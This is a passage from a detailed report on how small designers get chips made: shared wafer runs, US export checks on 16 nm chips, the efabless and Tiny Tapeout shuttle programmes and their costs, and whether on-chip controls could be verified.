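Some of the secrecy arises because the hub delivers intact wafers, which its users need for their additional processing. Unlike Muse's customers, each user therefore receives everyone else's circuits along with its own. Users can accept this more easily in a private run with known participants.

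None of the hub's restrictions is typical of a 28 nm run. Academics can use the same node through Europractice, and companies can use it through Muse, with no requirement to keep the chips in one country. The restrictions reflect the hub's defence funding and the subsidy at least as much as the technology. At smaller nodes, though, US law imposes a check on foundries whichever broker the customer uses.

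### The US rule for chips at 16 nm and below

The US Department of Commerce introduced this check in January 2025, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits*. It covers logic chips made at the 16/14 nm node or below, and any logic chip with non-planar transistors, such as fin-shaped ones. A foundry or packaging company that wants to export such a chip must presume it is an advanced chip for data centres. The rule applies to foundries outside the United States because they depend on American technology, software and tools.

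A foundry can overcome the presumption in three ways, and a second rule narrowed two of them in November 2026:

| Who vouches for the chip | Condition | Change in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The designer | The US government has approved the designer, or the designer meets the conditions for "authorized" status | Still available |
| The foundry | It packages the chip itself, outside Macau and countries under a US arms embargo, and attests that the transistor count is below the limit | Closed to designers from listed countries |
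| A packaging company | It is on the government's approved list and attests to the same limit | Closed to designers from listed countries |

The basic limit is 30 billion transistors in the finished package. For chips without high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory common in AI accelerators, the limit rises to 35 billion for exports in 2027 and to 40 billion from 2029. An Nvidia H100 has 80 billion. Under earlier guidance, foundries were to treat a chip with more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory as a red flag, but the Bureau concluded that chips with fewer transistors could still exceed its performance thresholds.

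A customer's chip on a shared run would be far below the limit of 30 billion transistors. The smallest slot on Intel's 16 nm process, at 4 mm², has room for about 12 million gates, or about 48 million transistors at four per gate. That is roughly one six-hundredth of the limit. The Bureau's method would give a higher count, because it multiplies the chip's area by the density the process can achieve. But even at three times the density, a chip would have to measure about 825 mm², nearly a full exposure field, to reach the limit.

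Yet the node alone triggers the presumption, whatever the chip's size, so someone still has to vouch for a 1 mm² test circuit at 16 nm. This is awkward for small customers because two of the three routes depend on whoever packages the chip, and shared runs normally deliver unpackaged dies.

The first list of approved designers names 33 companies, including Nvidia, Apple and Intel. "Authorized" status is easier to obtain. It covers designers with headquarters in Taiwan or in specified countries, most of which belong to multilateral export-control agreements. These designers must not be located in Macau or an arms-embargoed country such as China, or have their ultimate parent company there. They must also agree to give the foundry information for its quarterly reports to the Bureau.

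This easier status was temporary. The original rule let designers hold it without applying for approval until 13 April 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) moved the date to 31 December 2026. After that, a designer has to have applied for approval, and its authorised status lasts only 180 days from the application. The Bureau expected about 20 more designers to gain approval because of the extension, while hundreds of institutions use Europractice.

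The Bureau of Industry and Security made the November change in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November. It mainly concerns data centres that rent computing power to Chinese companies, but it also affects chip designers. According to a Korean newspaper report by 이형두 (2026), *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려*, designers lose the two transistor-count routes if they are located in, or have an ultimate parent based in, countries of concern such as China and Russia, or in Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil. Small and medium-sized design firms without approved status had been the main users of these routes, according to the same report.

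For many other small customers, the presumption now seems to matter less than the 2025 text suggests. That text relied on the AI Diffusion Rule's worldwide licence requirement for advanced chips, but the government never enforced that rule and formally rescinded most of it in November. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), licence requirements by destination now apply to three groups of countries and the five newly added ones. A German university could probably receive a 16 nm test chip without a licence even if nobody had overcome the presumption, but a start-up in Singapore or Brazil would find it harder. The terms could still change, as the Bureau is taking comments until 19 January 2027.

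### What the checks look for

The Bureau designed the foundry rule to catch customers who misstate how powerful a chip is or who will receive it. The Bureau reports persistent attempts to evade its controls through intermediaries and shell companies. A foundry that makes chips for an authorised designer must therefore complete a vetting form. The questions cover whether the designer is a legitimate business, whether it or any other party appears on US screening lists, and whether the transaction has suspicious features, such as a freight company as the final destination or a buyer who seems to be paying too much.

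If the answer to one of these questions is "yes", the foundry can still make the sale, but it must investigate first. Every quarter, it sends the Bureau a report with the designer's name and address, the product names and the quantities sold. The Bureau placed this duty on foundries because only a few can make such chips, whereas there are many designers and packaging companies.

Checking who owns an organisation is harder than checking whether its name is on a list. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) keeps suspended until 10 January 2027 a rule that would extend some restrictions from listed organisations to their affiliates. However, the foundry rule already takes account of a designer's ultimate parent company.

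None of these checks requires a designer to say whether a chip has on-chip controls, such as a location check, a usage limit or a licence check. The Bureau vets the customer and the transaction, and its technical test uses the node and the number of transistors. The Northwest hub reviews whether a project suits the process and has a plan for the additional layers. The foundry rule doesn't apply to ordinary 28 nm, 65 nm or 130 nm chips, so most designs on Europractice's runs fall outside it.

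Adding a question about on-chip controls and verifying the answer would also be hard. The Bureau notes that contracts may prevent a foundry from analysing a customer's design file, and that judging a chip's performance from the file is difficult even when the foundry is allowed to analyse it. The Bureau chose the node because the foundry knows it immediately, and the transistor count because the foundry and the packager can confirm it together. Neither number would show whether a chip contained a licence check or whether the check worked.

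## Google's free shuttles, the end of efabless and its successors

Designers who sign the confidentiality agreement for a process design kit also can't publish their complete chip designs, according to Raspberry Pi's magazine. Google and SkyWater removed this restriction for SkyWater's 130 nm process in July 2020, when they put its kit, SKY130, on GitHub for anyone to download.

### What an open kit changes

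The process was already old by then. *Google/SkyWater and the Promise of the Open PDK* dates the node to 2001 and notes that some technical details remained hidden. But the kit contained enough to make a chip. A designer could start work before finding a broker and could ask anyone to check the layout for mistakes.

Efabless, a Californian company that organised shared runs, added OpenLane, free software that automates the steps from RTL to layout. Google's *Open source PDKs joining the Linux Foundation’s CHIPS Alliance* (2023) points out that an open kit and free tools let other people repeat a designer's checks and compare the results.

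An open kit also means the foundry no longer knows who is designing for its process. It learns of a design only when someone asks to have it made, so any check on the designer has to happen then.

Two more foundries followed. In August 2022, Google released GF180MCU, the kit for a GlobalFoundries 180 nm process. The largest ready-made memory block Google listed for it holds 512 bytes (Google, 2022). IHP's open kit, SG13G2, is for a 130 nm process that adds bipolar transistors, which suit circuits mixing digital logic with analog signals. Google and GlobalFoundries' *GF180MCU PDK* and IHP's documentation each describe their kit as an experimental preview not meant for production, although manufacturers have used the underlying processes to make chips in large quantities.

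None of these kits covers a newer node. In July 2022, Google (2022) promised an open kit for SkyWater's 90 nm process by the end of the year, but its November 2023 review of the programme listed no runs at 90 nm. *Toward Open-Source Chiplets for HPC and AI* (2025) lists the lack of advanced open kits among the main remaining obstacles to complex open designs, and says that only the foundries can remove it.

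### Forty designs at a time

Google began funding free runs on SKY130 in November 2020, which efabless operated and anyone could apply to join. For the second run, Google covered manufacturing, packaging, circuit boards and shipping, according to the rules in Efabless' *Open MPW*.

In return, designers had to publish the whole project under an open-source licence, including everything needed to regenerate the layout. Applicants also gave their full name and physical address and accepted a service agreement. Efabless ran the design-rule and layout-versus-schematic checks automatically.

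The terms were almost the opposite of those for a commercial run, where the customer promises secrecy. Anyone could find out whether one of these chips contained a usage limit or a licence check by reading the source files and regenerating the layout from them.

Each design had to fit inside Caravel, a ready-made chip with space for the user's circuit. Caravel supplied power, a clock, 38 configurable external connections, and a small processor with 3 kilobytes of memory. The processor set up the connections and could monitor 128 signals in the user's circuit.

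Efabless advertised about 10 mm² of user space. Kim and colleagues give the dimensions as 2.92 mm by 3.52 mm, or 10.3 mm², but count only 4.9 mm² of that as available for a project and the rest as overhead. The Danish class used the same template in 2026 and its design measures 10 mm², so efabless's figure seems closer to what designers could use.

Efabless required Caravel because it made chips easier to design and test. A shuttle operator could similarly require an on-chip control in every chip on its runs, though customers who objected could go to another operator.

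The first run filled its 40 places within a 30-day submission period. SkyWater (2021) reported that software developers, FPGA users and others who weren't chip specialists submitted about 60% of the designs. The projects included five small processor systems, a cryptocurrency miner and a radio for amateur satellites.

By July 2022, Google had paid for six runs carrying 240 designs, out of more than 364 submissions. By November 2023, it had paid for nine runs, including a trial run at GlobalFoundries, carrying 360 designs out of more than 600 submissions. The share of submissions that won a place therefore fell from about two-thirds in the first six runs to about half in the next three. Another GlobalFoundries run, which closed in December 2023, would bring the total to 400 designs if efabless filled and completed it.

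These totals overstate the number of different circuits because, according to the public archive of the designs, foss-eda-tools, three entries in the fifth run repeated group submissions from earlier runs. The archive also lists a few small machine-learning circuits, including one in the third run that contained a neural network already trained to recognise handwritten digits and one in the seventh that could train a network on the chip.

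### The fault in the shared frame

When the first wafers came back in 2021, Efabless reported trouble controlling the chips' connections. The cause was a timing error in Caravel, according to Hackaday's *Remoticon 2021 Matt Venn Helps You Make ASICs* (2022).

A storage element in a chip reads its input at each clock tick, and the input has to stay steady for a moment afterwards. If the clock signal arrives late at one element, the element before it may already have changed to its next value, and the late element stores the wrong bit. Engineers call this a hold violation. Running the chip more slowly doesn't fix it, because it comes from the difference between two arrival times, which a slower clock doesn't change.

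Caravel set up its connections by passing a string of bits along a chain of these elements. Hold violations put some bits in the wrong place and misconfigured the connections, so even a correct user circuit could have no reliable way to send or receive signals.

Some users' circuits had similar faults. Jeff DiCorpo (2021), in *Instructions for verifying timing on MPW projects*, warned on behalf of efabless that older versions of OpenLane had passed designs with hold violations. The fault probably affected digital designs in the first two runs unless their designers had checked timing with separate software.

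Efabless shipped the chips anyway. Each team received 300 packaged chips and more than 100 bare dies. In *MPW-1 Parts Are Shipping!!*, DiCorpo (2021) suggested testing them to find one that worked at least partly. Because the design files were open, Matt Venn, the founder of Tiny Tapeout, had access to the layout as well as the circuit description, so he could identify the fault and plan a way around it.

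Efabless found the fault after designers had submitted their projects for the second run. It delayed manufacture to install a new version of Caravel, but in August 2022 DiCorpo (2022) told the designers, in *Delivery of MPW-2 silicon and bring up assistance*, that this version also had problems with digital connections. By then, the chips from the third run were being packaged and designers had submitted their projects for the sixth. Efabless put manufacture of the fourth and later runs on hold.

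Its tests of the second run give the best available measure of the damage. DiCorpo's *Monday MPW-2 Update* (2022) of 26 September reported that 4 of 18 chips could set up all their connections, and that many of the others could set up 70–85% of them. The *Monday MPW-2 Update* (2022) from two weeks earlier reported that the fault did not affect the analog connections used by 12 of the 40 projects.

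To rescue the digital designs, efabless built a test kit that measured the pattern of errors in each chip and worked out a string of bits to compensate for it. The string differed from chip to chip, so teams had to calibrate each one separately, and some connections could still fail. The kits and chips began shipping in late November 2022, according to DiCorpo's *Monday MPW-2 Update* (2022), 17 months after the June 2021 deadline for designs. Efabless had planned to deliver them in December 2021.

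Efabless redesigned Caravel and checked it with both open-source and proprietary software. DiCorpo also asked designers in the seventh run to do an extra timing check and to build default connection settings into their chips in case the processor failed.

The repair worked. In *Taping Out Open Source Silicon in Practice*, Wright (2023) reports problems in runs one to five and dates efabless's first success on both SKY130 and GF180MCU to May and June 2023, about two years after the first tapeout. Caravel passed all its automated tests in the GlobalFoundries trial run, which had 29 weeks between the submission deadline and the planned shipping date.

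Neither Google's review nor Wright's slides include a count of how many of the 360 designs worked. The five troubled runs had room for 200 of them, but not all 200 failed. Some were analog, others worked after calibration, and efabless had stopped the later runs before manufacture to look for a solution. The successful tests in 2023 were of Caravel, so they don't show how many users' circuits worked inside it.

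### Why a full order book matters

Efabless launched a paid service, chipIgnite, in May 2021. It used the same process and frame but accepted private commercial designs, including ones with licensed blocks that the designer couldn't publish (Efabless, 2021).

A place on a shuttle cost $9,750. Business Wire reported that the price covered five test boards and either 100 chips in ordinary packages or 300 in very small ones. Customers could also order 1,000 chips at $20 each. In 2026, the smallest order on GlobalFoundries' 130 nm process through Europractice costs more than twice the $9,750 shuttle price, and the dies arrive unpackaged. Efabless' *Chip Creation Made Simple* listed four runs in 2023 and 2024, with delivery 144 to 170 days after tapeout.

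At this price, the 360 places in Google's programme would have cost about $3.5 million. Google's money also protected efabless from the risk of unsold places. The number of places an operator must sell to cover its costs is

places needed = fixed cost of the run ÷ (price of a place − cost of serving one customer).

The Paul Scherrer Institute's figure of $150,000 for a 110 nm mask set is a rough guide to what an operator would pay for masks. At $9,750 a place, the operator would have to sell 16 places to cover that amount. A full run of 40 places would bring in $390,000, while a half-full run would bring in $195,000, leaving $45,000 after the masks, or $2,250 per customer, for wafers, packaging, boards and staff.

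Google's sponsorship had stopped by February 2025, according to *Wildcat* (2025), a paper on small processors for teaching. Efabless needed paying customers but had never had many. Wright counted 114 chipIgnite designs in the roughly two years to July 2023, which would fill fewer than three runs of 40 designs each. In early 2025, Michael Wishart of efabless said that 50 academic institutions were using its services and that customers had completed 80 commercial designs since the company began.

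The prices were probably too low for so few orders. Tiny Tapeout (2025) describes its old prices through efabless as subsidised and estimates that it would need about 50 times its current volume to get them again.

Efabless closed in March 2025, less than a month after Wishart predicted a bright future for it. The company blamed "funding challenges" in its notice. Halfacree reports in *Open Source Silicon Project Tiny Tapeout Hits Trouble* that a grant the company was counting on did not arrive, while Tiny Tapeout says a funding round fell through. Either way, the company depended on outside money to survive.

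The closure left customers' chips at several stages of manufacture. Tiny Tapeout had bought places for three batches of designs, according to its article *Efabless shuts down*. The eighth batch was waiting for packaging, the ninth was still at SkyWater's factory and the tenth had not gone to the foundry.

A successor company later bought the chips from the eighth batch and had them packaged. Tiny Tapeout received 100 packaged chips and 100 bare dies in September 2025. It expected SkyWater would never finish the ninth batch, and it cancelled the tenth. Customers could move their designs to other runs, and Tiny Tapeout has since resumed its regular schedule. A small designer who pays in advance therefore depends on the operator's finances as well as the foundry's process, and may lose months even if a replacement run is free.

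### ChipFoundry and Cadence

Two services restored access to SKY130 in 2025, and wafer.space did the same for GF180MCU. The former Google employee who had started the free runs founded wafer.space.

DiCorpo and Mohamed Kassem, a co-founder of efabless, started ChipFoundry. In September 2025, ChipFoundry (2025) announced that it had bought efabless's technology, including 15 patents. According to Tiny Tapeout, ChipFoundry goes ahead with a run only if customers take at least half the places. It decides two months before the final deadline, and if there are too few orders, it moves the designs to the next run.

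Tiny Tapeout's *ChipFoundry Sky130 Shuttle Confirmed* reports that the first run, in September 2025, was approved early once commitments covered the costs of the foundry and other suppliers. The rule protects ChipFoundry from an expensive, nearly empty run, but it leaves customers unsure whether a run will go ahead. A university class might learn halfway through a course that its chips will be delayed until the next run.

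ChipFoundry also seems to charge more than efabless did. Pezzarossa and colleagues paid about €15,000, at least 50% more than chipIgnite's old price. If a run still has 40 places, selling half of them at that price would bring in about €300,000, only slightly less than efabless would have earned from a full run.

Cadence, an American chip-design software company, started its own service after efabless closed. SkyWater's *Lowering Barriers to Silicon* gives the terms of the first run, in May 2025. For $10,000, a customer received 40 bare dies and had to arrange packaging and testing. The layout could measure up to 3.588 mm by 5.188 mm (18.6 mm²). There was no compulsory frame, so designers could use all of this area but had to provide the power supply and outside connections themselves.

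For the second run, Cadence (2025) charged $10,000–12,000, with the higher price for a version of the process that includes memory that keeps its data without power. The deadline was 16 January 2026, and Cadence expected to deliver the dies in July. SkyWater scheduled its own shared 130 nm run with a cutoff one day earlier, so Cadence may be reselling space on it. If so, Cadence takes less risk than an operator that has to fill a run alone. Cadence can also benefit because students who learn its software may later use it at work.

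Cadence's customers on the first run included a Georgia Tech student club with a processor and a class at the University of California, Berkeley, with two designs, one of them a dual-core processor system. Cadence accepts commercial and non-commercial customers worldwide and allows designs made with any software. Customers sign a legal agreement and their designs must pass the layout checks, but the customers are responsible for whether the circuit works. Cadence supplies a seal ring with an identification number for each design, which may help to trace a die but isn't an on-chip control.

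The table compares the terms on SKY130. Publication was a condition of Google's funding, and the paid services have dropped it.

| Service | Price of a place | Space for the design | Duty to publish the design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google-funded runs, now ended | Free | About 10 mm² | Yes, under an open-source licence |
| Efabless's chipIgnite, now closed | $9,750 | About 10 mm² | No |
| ChipFoundry | About €15,000 | About 10 mm² | Probably not |
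| Cadence | $10,000–12,000 | 18.6 mm² | None stated |

ChipFoundry's entry is an inference. Its announcement includes start-ups and product developers among the intended customers and doesn't mention a requirement to publish designs. The chipIgnite service, which ChipFoundry took over, also accepted private designs.

Customers on these paid runs use a public kit but don't have to publish their circuits. An authority looking for an on-chip control could no longer count on finding the source files online. It would have to ask the designer or operator for them, or examine the finished chip.

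IHP uses price to encourage openness. Grabinski (2025), in *Low Cost Open Source MPW Access with IHP 130nm BiCMOS OpenPDK*, explains that IHP's special rates apply to open-source designs, while private designs get 20% off the regular price. The basic order is 20 bare dies, and manufacture takes six to eight months.

IHP has also used German public money to provide free shuttle places. It lists seven submission dates in 2024 and 2025, with 670 mm² available in total, all for non-commercial work such as teaching and research. *IHP Offers Open Source Chip Designs a Shot* reports that designs should be smaller than 2 mm² and ideally come from first-time submitters.

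The funding also restricted what Tiny Tapeout could do with the finished chips from these runs. It could not sell them, but it could lend them for up to two years, and only to people in the European Union and Switzerland. For designers elsewhere, it planned a remote laboratory where they could test their circuits over the internet.

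## Tiny Tapeout: hundreds of designs on one chip

A place on a ChipFoundry run costs $15,000 with the required development kit, according to Kim and colleagues, far more than most hobbyists would spend on a first chip. Tiny Tapeout buys such places and divides each one among several hundred designs. On an ordinary shared run, a saw cuts the customers' designs apart into separate dies, but Tiny Tapeout's designs stay together on one die and take turns using its pins.

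### How the designs share one set of pins

Tiny Tapeout sells area in tiles. On SkyWater's 130 nm process, a tile measures about 160 by 100 µm (0.016 mm²) and has room for about 1,000 logic gates, according to Tiny Tapeout's *FAQ*. The software's target is to fill only 60% of a tile with gates, because the wires between them usually need more space than the gates. A larger design can take up several tiles.

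The packaged chip has only 64 pins, so hundreds of designs have to share them. A selection circuit, called the multiplexer, connects one design at a time. According to a Tiny Tapeout data sheet, the multiplexer consists of a controller, a bundle of wires called the spine, and 32 branch units along the spine. Each unit serves up to 16 designs, for a maximum of 512, and each design can occupy up to 16 tiles.

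To select design number 12, the user resets a counter in the controller to zero and sends it 12 pulses. The controller puts the count on the spine. Every branch unit has a fixed address and compares it with part of that number. The unit whose address matches uses the remaining bits to pick one of its designs, then connects that design to the spine, which leads to the pins. All the other designs receive zeros at their inputs, and electronic switches disconnect their outputs from the spine so they can't interfere.

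The selected design has eight inputs, eight outputs and eight bidirectional connections, plus a clock and a reset. The development board that comes with the chip supplies the clock, which the user can set from 1 Hz to 66.5 MHz. Tiny Tapeout's *Clock* puts the practical limit at around 66 MHz, the rated maximum for SkyWater's input circuits.

Getting data out is slower. Tiny Tapeout's *GPIO pins* gives a rated limit of 33 MHz for outputs, though SkyWater's documentation doesn't make clear exactly what that figure means. If each of the eight output pins sends 33 million bits a second, the design can deliver 33 megabytes a second. Tiny Tapeout also measured a delay of up to 20 nanoseconds for a signal to travel in through the multiplexer and out again. At 66 MHz, a clock cycle lasts only 15 nanoseconds, so a design that uses external memory has to allow for the delay.

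### From source code to layout in an afternoon

A designer needs only a computer and an internet connection, and starts from a template on the code-sharing site GitHub. Beginners can draw their circuit in a graphical tool called Wokwi, and others write it in Verilog, a hardware description language. Each time the designer uploads a change, GitHub's servers run the free programs Yosys, which turns the description into logic gates, and LibreLane, which places and connects them. The designer can inspect the finished layout in a browser and replace it with a better version until the shuttle closes to submissions.

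*From RTL to Prompt Coding*, which Tiny Tapeout's founder Matt Venn co-wrote, tested how little experience people need to design a circuit. Eighteen students from German high schools worked in eight groups for 90 minutes, including a 15-minute introduction. Only three had heard of chip design, and only four had ever programmed. A language model wrote the Verilog from their descriptions, and a simulator showed the picture the circuit would draw on a screen.

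All eight designs worked in simulation and produced a layout ready for manufacture. Six fitted on one tile each, while a jumping stick figure needed four. *From RTL to Prompt Coding* also reports that an animation of falling leaves ran correctly in the simulator but contained code that the software couldn't turn into gates. Two designs were too big for their tile, and the students needed an instructor to fix that. The task was also narrow, since the model had worked examples and a ready-made display controller to build on, and the test ended at the layout.

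At a workshop in Sheffield, more than 120 students from ten universities went from an idea to a submitted design in one afternoon, according to the University of Sheffield.

### Prices and the runs of 2026

Kim and colleagues list a tile at $80 and the development kit at $440, so the smallest order costs $520. That is cheap only because a tile covers just 0.016 mm². The tile price works out to $5,000 per square millimetre, nearly three times GlobalFoundries' standard 130 nm rate.

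According to Tiny Tapeout, the price of an order depends on the size of the design, the run and whether the circuit is digital or analog. An online calculator gives the current figure. Individuals can also get a limited number of early-bird places at a lower price. Subsidies can lower the price considerably. German public money paid for the silicon on an IHP run that closed in September 2025, and Tiny Tapeout charged €50 for a tile, €100 for the kit and €25 for shipping. Some people pay nothing for their area, and Tiny Tapeout's *News* lists free places in 2026 for Swiss residents on one run and for some members of IEEE, the engineers' association, on another.

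The table shows the public chips on Tiny Tapeout's list that closed in 2026, up to the end of November. ChipFoundry organises the SkyWater runs, and wafer.space organises the GlobalFoundries runs.

| Chip | Foundry | Closed | Designs | Estimated shipping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TTIHP26a | IHP | 23 March | 283 | 10 April 2027 |
| TTSKY26a | SkyWater | 11 May | 289 | 14 March 2027 |
| TTSKY26b | SkyWater | 18 May | 273 | 14 March 2027 |
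| TTGF26a | GlobalFoundries | 22 June | 95 | 12 December 2026 |
| TTGF26b | GlobalFoundries | 22 June | 90 | 12 December 2026 |
| TTSKY26c | SkyWater | 7 September | 242 | 11 April 2027 |
| TTIHP26b | IHP | 21 September | 123 | 20 September 2027 |
| TTSKY26d | SkyWater | 30 November | 286 | 25 June 2027 |
| TTSKY26e | SkyWater | 30 November | 211 | 25 June 2027 |

These nine chips carry 1,892 designs, almost as many as Tiny Tapeout handled in its first three years. Four more, all for GlobalFoundries, were due to close on 7 December.

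The wait between a run closing and its kits shipping is a little under six months at GlobalFoundries, seven to ten months at SkyWater and about a year at IHP. These estimates can slip. In September 2025, Tiny Tapeout expected to ship the kits from that month's SkyWater run around April 2026, but it later listed the date as 3 July.

### Every buyer receives every design

Because the designs share a die, anyone who buys a kit gets a copy of all of them and can switch from one to another. Under Tiny Tapeout's *Terms and Conditions*, designers agree that other participants will receive their design, that Tiny Tapeout will publish it and its documentation, and that its licence will be compatible with Apache 2.0, a common open-source licence that allows others to change and redistribute the work.

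A company therefore can't keep a circuit secret on these chips or use a licensed block whose owner forbids publication. The FOSSi Foundation (2026), which supports open-source chip design, points out that designers who want privacy can use wafer.space, which makes a separate chip for each project and lets customers keep theirs off the public list.

As with Google's free runs, an authority could search the published files for a usage limit or a licence check, but it couldn't assume Tiny Tapeout had already done so. The terms allow Tiny Tapeout to refuse any design but don't require it to review one. Designers must declare that they aren't in a sanctioned country or on a US restricted list, and that their design doesn't fall under US arms-export rules or most other US export controls. The terms don't mention on-chip controls.

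### From one supplier to three foundries

Publication also helped Tiny Tapeout recover from the closure of efabless, which left three Tiny Tapeout chips unfinished. A Verilog description isn't tied to one foundry's process, so Tiny Tapeout could take most of the digital designs from all three chips and generate new layouts for IHP. It couldn't move the analog designs this way because their designers had drawn them for SkyWater's transistors. The replacement chip holds 547 designs, more than the 512 that the older multiplexer allowed. Tiny Tapeout (2026) announced the chip's arrival from packaging in February.

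Tiny Tapeout also sent the designs from all three chips to Cadence's SkyWater run in June 2025. Each slot on that run provides 40 bare dies, which is enough to test the designs but not to send every customer a chip. Affected customers could also have their designs made on a later run at no extra charge.

Kits with the original eighth chip, which ChipFoundry had rescued, shipped on 1 December 2025, almost 15 months after the run closed. The original ninth chip, with 369 designs, still has no delivery date on Tiny Tapeout's list.

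In 2025, Tiny Tapeout sent 12 chips to three foundries, according to its *2025 Year in Review*, so one supplier's failure would no longer stop everything. This creates extra work, because a layout made for SkyWater can't be used for an IHP run and the designer has to generate it again from the right template. GlobalFoundries' 180 nm process fits only about half as much logic into the same area, so Tiny Tapeout's *Wafer.space* announced larger tiles there to keep the capacity at about 1,000 logic cells. Tiny Tapeout's *wafer.space GF180* has since confirmed that the first chip from this process works.

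The IHP chips from the publicly funded runs came with the strictest conditions. According to the loan terms quoted in Halfacree's *Tiny Tapeout Opens an IHP Shuttle for Your Open Source Chip Designs*, the chips remain IHP's property. The designer borrows them for testing, for two years by default, and must return them if asked, but may keep the circuit board. The designer may not sell the chips or use them commercially, and needs written approval to lend them to anyone else.

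Tiny Tapeout could ship chips from its September 2025 run only to the European Union and Switzerland, even though customers had paid for their tiles. It said that year that it was looking into IHP runs with looser shipping rules for 2026. IHP also restricts access to chips from its own free runs, keeping them in a depot where anyone, not just the designer, can borrow a sample for a limited time.

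### Chipstitch and research-grade designs

Researchers who want to publish the speed and power consumption of a new circuit need more than Tiny Tapeout offers. Their circuits may run at more than 1 GHz, and the power drawn by a few hundred neighbouring designs could make it hard to measure the power drawn by one. Chipstitch, which Kim and colleagues published at the ICCAD chip-design conference in November 2026, is an attempt to keep the low price without these limits.

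The first problem is fitting circuits of different shapes together. Where two blocks touch, their edges may break one of the foundry's spacing rules, and the number of possible combinations grows quickly. Kim and colleagues allow only a few standard block shapes on a common grid. They then make one sample layout, the keystone, which contains every way these blocks and the channels between them can meet. Once the keystone passes the design-rule check, other arrangements of the same blocks should pass too. In a small trial, correcting four faults of one type in the keystone removed all 11 faults of that type from three other layouts.

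Once the shapes are fixed, a program moves the blocks around inside a shrinking rectangle. In 25 trials with 5 to 100 blocks, it filled 76% to 98% of the area. The easiest case took 75 seconds. The hardest, which had 100 blocks of five mixed types, took about 56 hours.

The connection between blocks must fit into a channel 20 µm wide. Separate wires from the controller to each block would soon fill it, so Chipstitch passes messages along a chain from one block to the next. Every block has a small relay station of 777 µm², which stays about the same size however many blocks there are. Each station also receives a copy of the clock, delayed to match the delay inside its block. This prevents hold violations at the boundary, the kind of fault that spoiled the early Caravel chips.

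A ring of power switches surrounds each block and turns it off when another is in use. Without them, the idle blocks could leak more current than a small processor uses.

To test the 25-block layout for Intel's 16 nm process, Kim and colleagues put a small matrix accelerator in the 14th block along the chain, loaded its data at 1 megabit per second and ran it at 1.75 GHz. The accelerator took 140 clock cycles, the same as it did alone, and its power consumption differed by less than 0.2% after they subtracted the leakage of the rest of the chip.

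All of this comes from simulating a finished layout, not from measuring a chip. Caravel's timing fault was found only when the first wafers came back, so a working Chipstitch die would be much better evidence.

The cost advantage, up to 9.9 times at 130 nm and 14.5 times at 16 nm, also depends on the comparison with separate chips that each have their own Caravel frame. Caravel is a 130 nm design, so Kim and colleagues estimate its scaled-down size for 16 nm, which gives an overhead of 0.157 mm² per chip. Their smallest circuit takes up 0.01 mm², so the frame would take up more than 90% of each separate chip, and most of the saving comes from not repeating it. The advantage shrinks with larger circuits because the frame is a smaller share of each chip.

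### What a tile can hold

A single tile is enough for a simple animation or a digital clock. A student group at the University of Toronto needed four tiles for a small processor, and had to cut the processor's memory from 256 bytes to 64 to make it fit (IEEE UofT ASIC, *SimProc*). Essenceia, working alone, completed a circuit that computes digital fingerprints of data (*BLAKE2s hashing accelerator*).

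Designers can use several tiles for more ambitious designs. Tiny Tapeout (2025) lists a small graphics processor and a system that can run a cut-down version of Linux among the 316 designs on one SkyWater chip. Another design multiplies matrices, the main operation in neural networks, in two-by-two blocks. Tiny Tapeout gives its top speed as just under 100 million operations a second. The illustrative home-designed chip in the first section, at a trillion operations a second, would be about ten thousand times faster.

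That is plenty for a class. Students learn the whole process, get a real chip and can study hundreds of published examples, though the chip may arrive after the course has ended.

Tiny Tapeout is a poor source of chips for a product. Each kit contains one chip, and a one-tile design uses about a five-hundredth of it and leaves the rest idle. Tiny Tapeout receives only about 100 chips from a SkyWater or IHP run, to share among all the participants. It sells them as development boards, without testing the designs or certifying the product. Even if it had enough stock, 100 kits at $440 each would cost $44,000. For about a third of that, a designer could buy a whole place from ChipFoundry and have 10 mm² of every die to themselves.

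## From dozens of prototypes to thousands of chips

Even a designer who buys a whole place on a shared run gets too few chips to sell. Europractice's customers at the foundry X-FAB get 50 dies and can buy at most 50 more, at €25 each, though sometimes no extras are available. The research institute imec charges €2,500 for an extra set of 25 photonic chips, which carry light, or €100 a chip.

### Why a shuttle can't supply a product

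Extra dies are scarce because a customer who wants more of one design has to pay for more of every design on the shared masks. A 200 mm wafer has room for about 1,470 dies of 20 mm². If 36 customers share the masks, each gets about 41 dies per wafer. At $2,000 a wafer, a customer reordering alone would pay about $49 per usable die. With its own masks, the customer could use all 1,470 dies, at $1.36 each.

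A reorder would also produce more copies of other customers' circuits, which their owners may not allow. Ansell, the founder of wafer.space, told Circuit Digest that foundries typically allow shuttle chips to be used for prototyping and testing but not sold, and that they usually run shuttles at a loss to attract customers.

Ansell sells a competing service, and the claim about losses doesn't seem to fit a full run at TSMC's 2026 prices, which would bring in more than the masks cost. A foundry could still lose money if many places went unsold, or if dozens of small customers took up too much of its engineers' time. Either way, a foundry that treats shuttles as advertising has little reason to sell thousands of chips through them.

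### A thousand dies at a time

wafer.space sells places on GlobalFoundries' 180 nm process, and each place comes with 1,000 dies. The table gives the terms of its third run, from wafer.space's *Budget silicon manufacturing*. The early prices ended on 30 September 2026.

| Place | Die area | Area inside the standard pad ring | Early price | Standard price | Standard price per mm² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
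| Full | 20.1 mm² | 12.9 mm² | $7,000 | $8,000 | $398 |
| Half (two shapes) | 9.9 mm² | 4.5 or 5.0 mm² | $4,000 | $5,000 | about $500 |
| Quarter | 4.9 mm² | 1.7 mm² | $2,000 | $3,000 | $612 |

The pad ring is the border of metal contacts that connects the circuit to the outside. It takes up about a third of a full place but nearly two-thirds of a quarter place. Designers can draw a smaller ring or leave it out, unless they want wafer.space to mount the chips on circuit boards.

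Europractice sells space on the same process for €913 per mm², so a 20 mm² design would cost about €18,300, more than twice wafer.space's standard price.

Much of the difference probably comes from the number of wafers. wafer.space appears to order enough of them to make the masks worthwhile for everyone. The largest exposure field has room for about 36 full places. Each wafer would then yield about 41 dies of each design, and an ordinary production lot of 25 wafers would yield just over 1,000. Every customer takes all the dies of its design, so little silicon is wasted.

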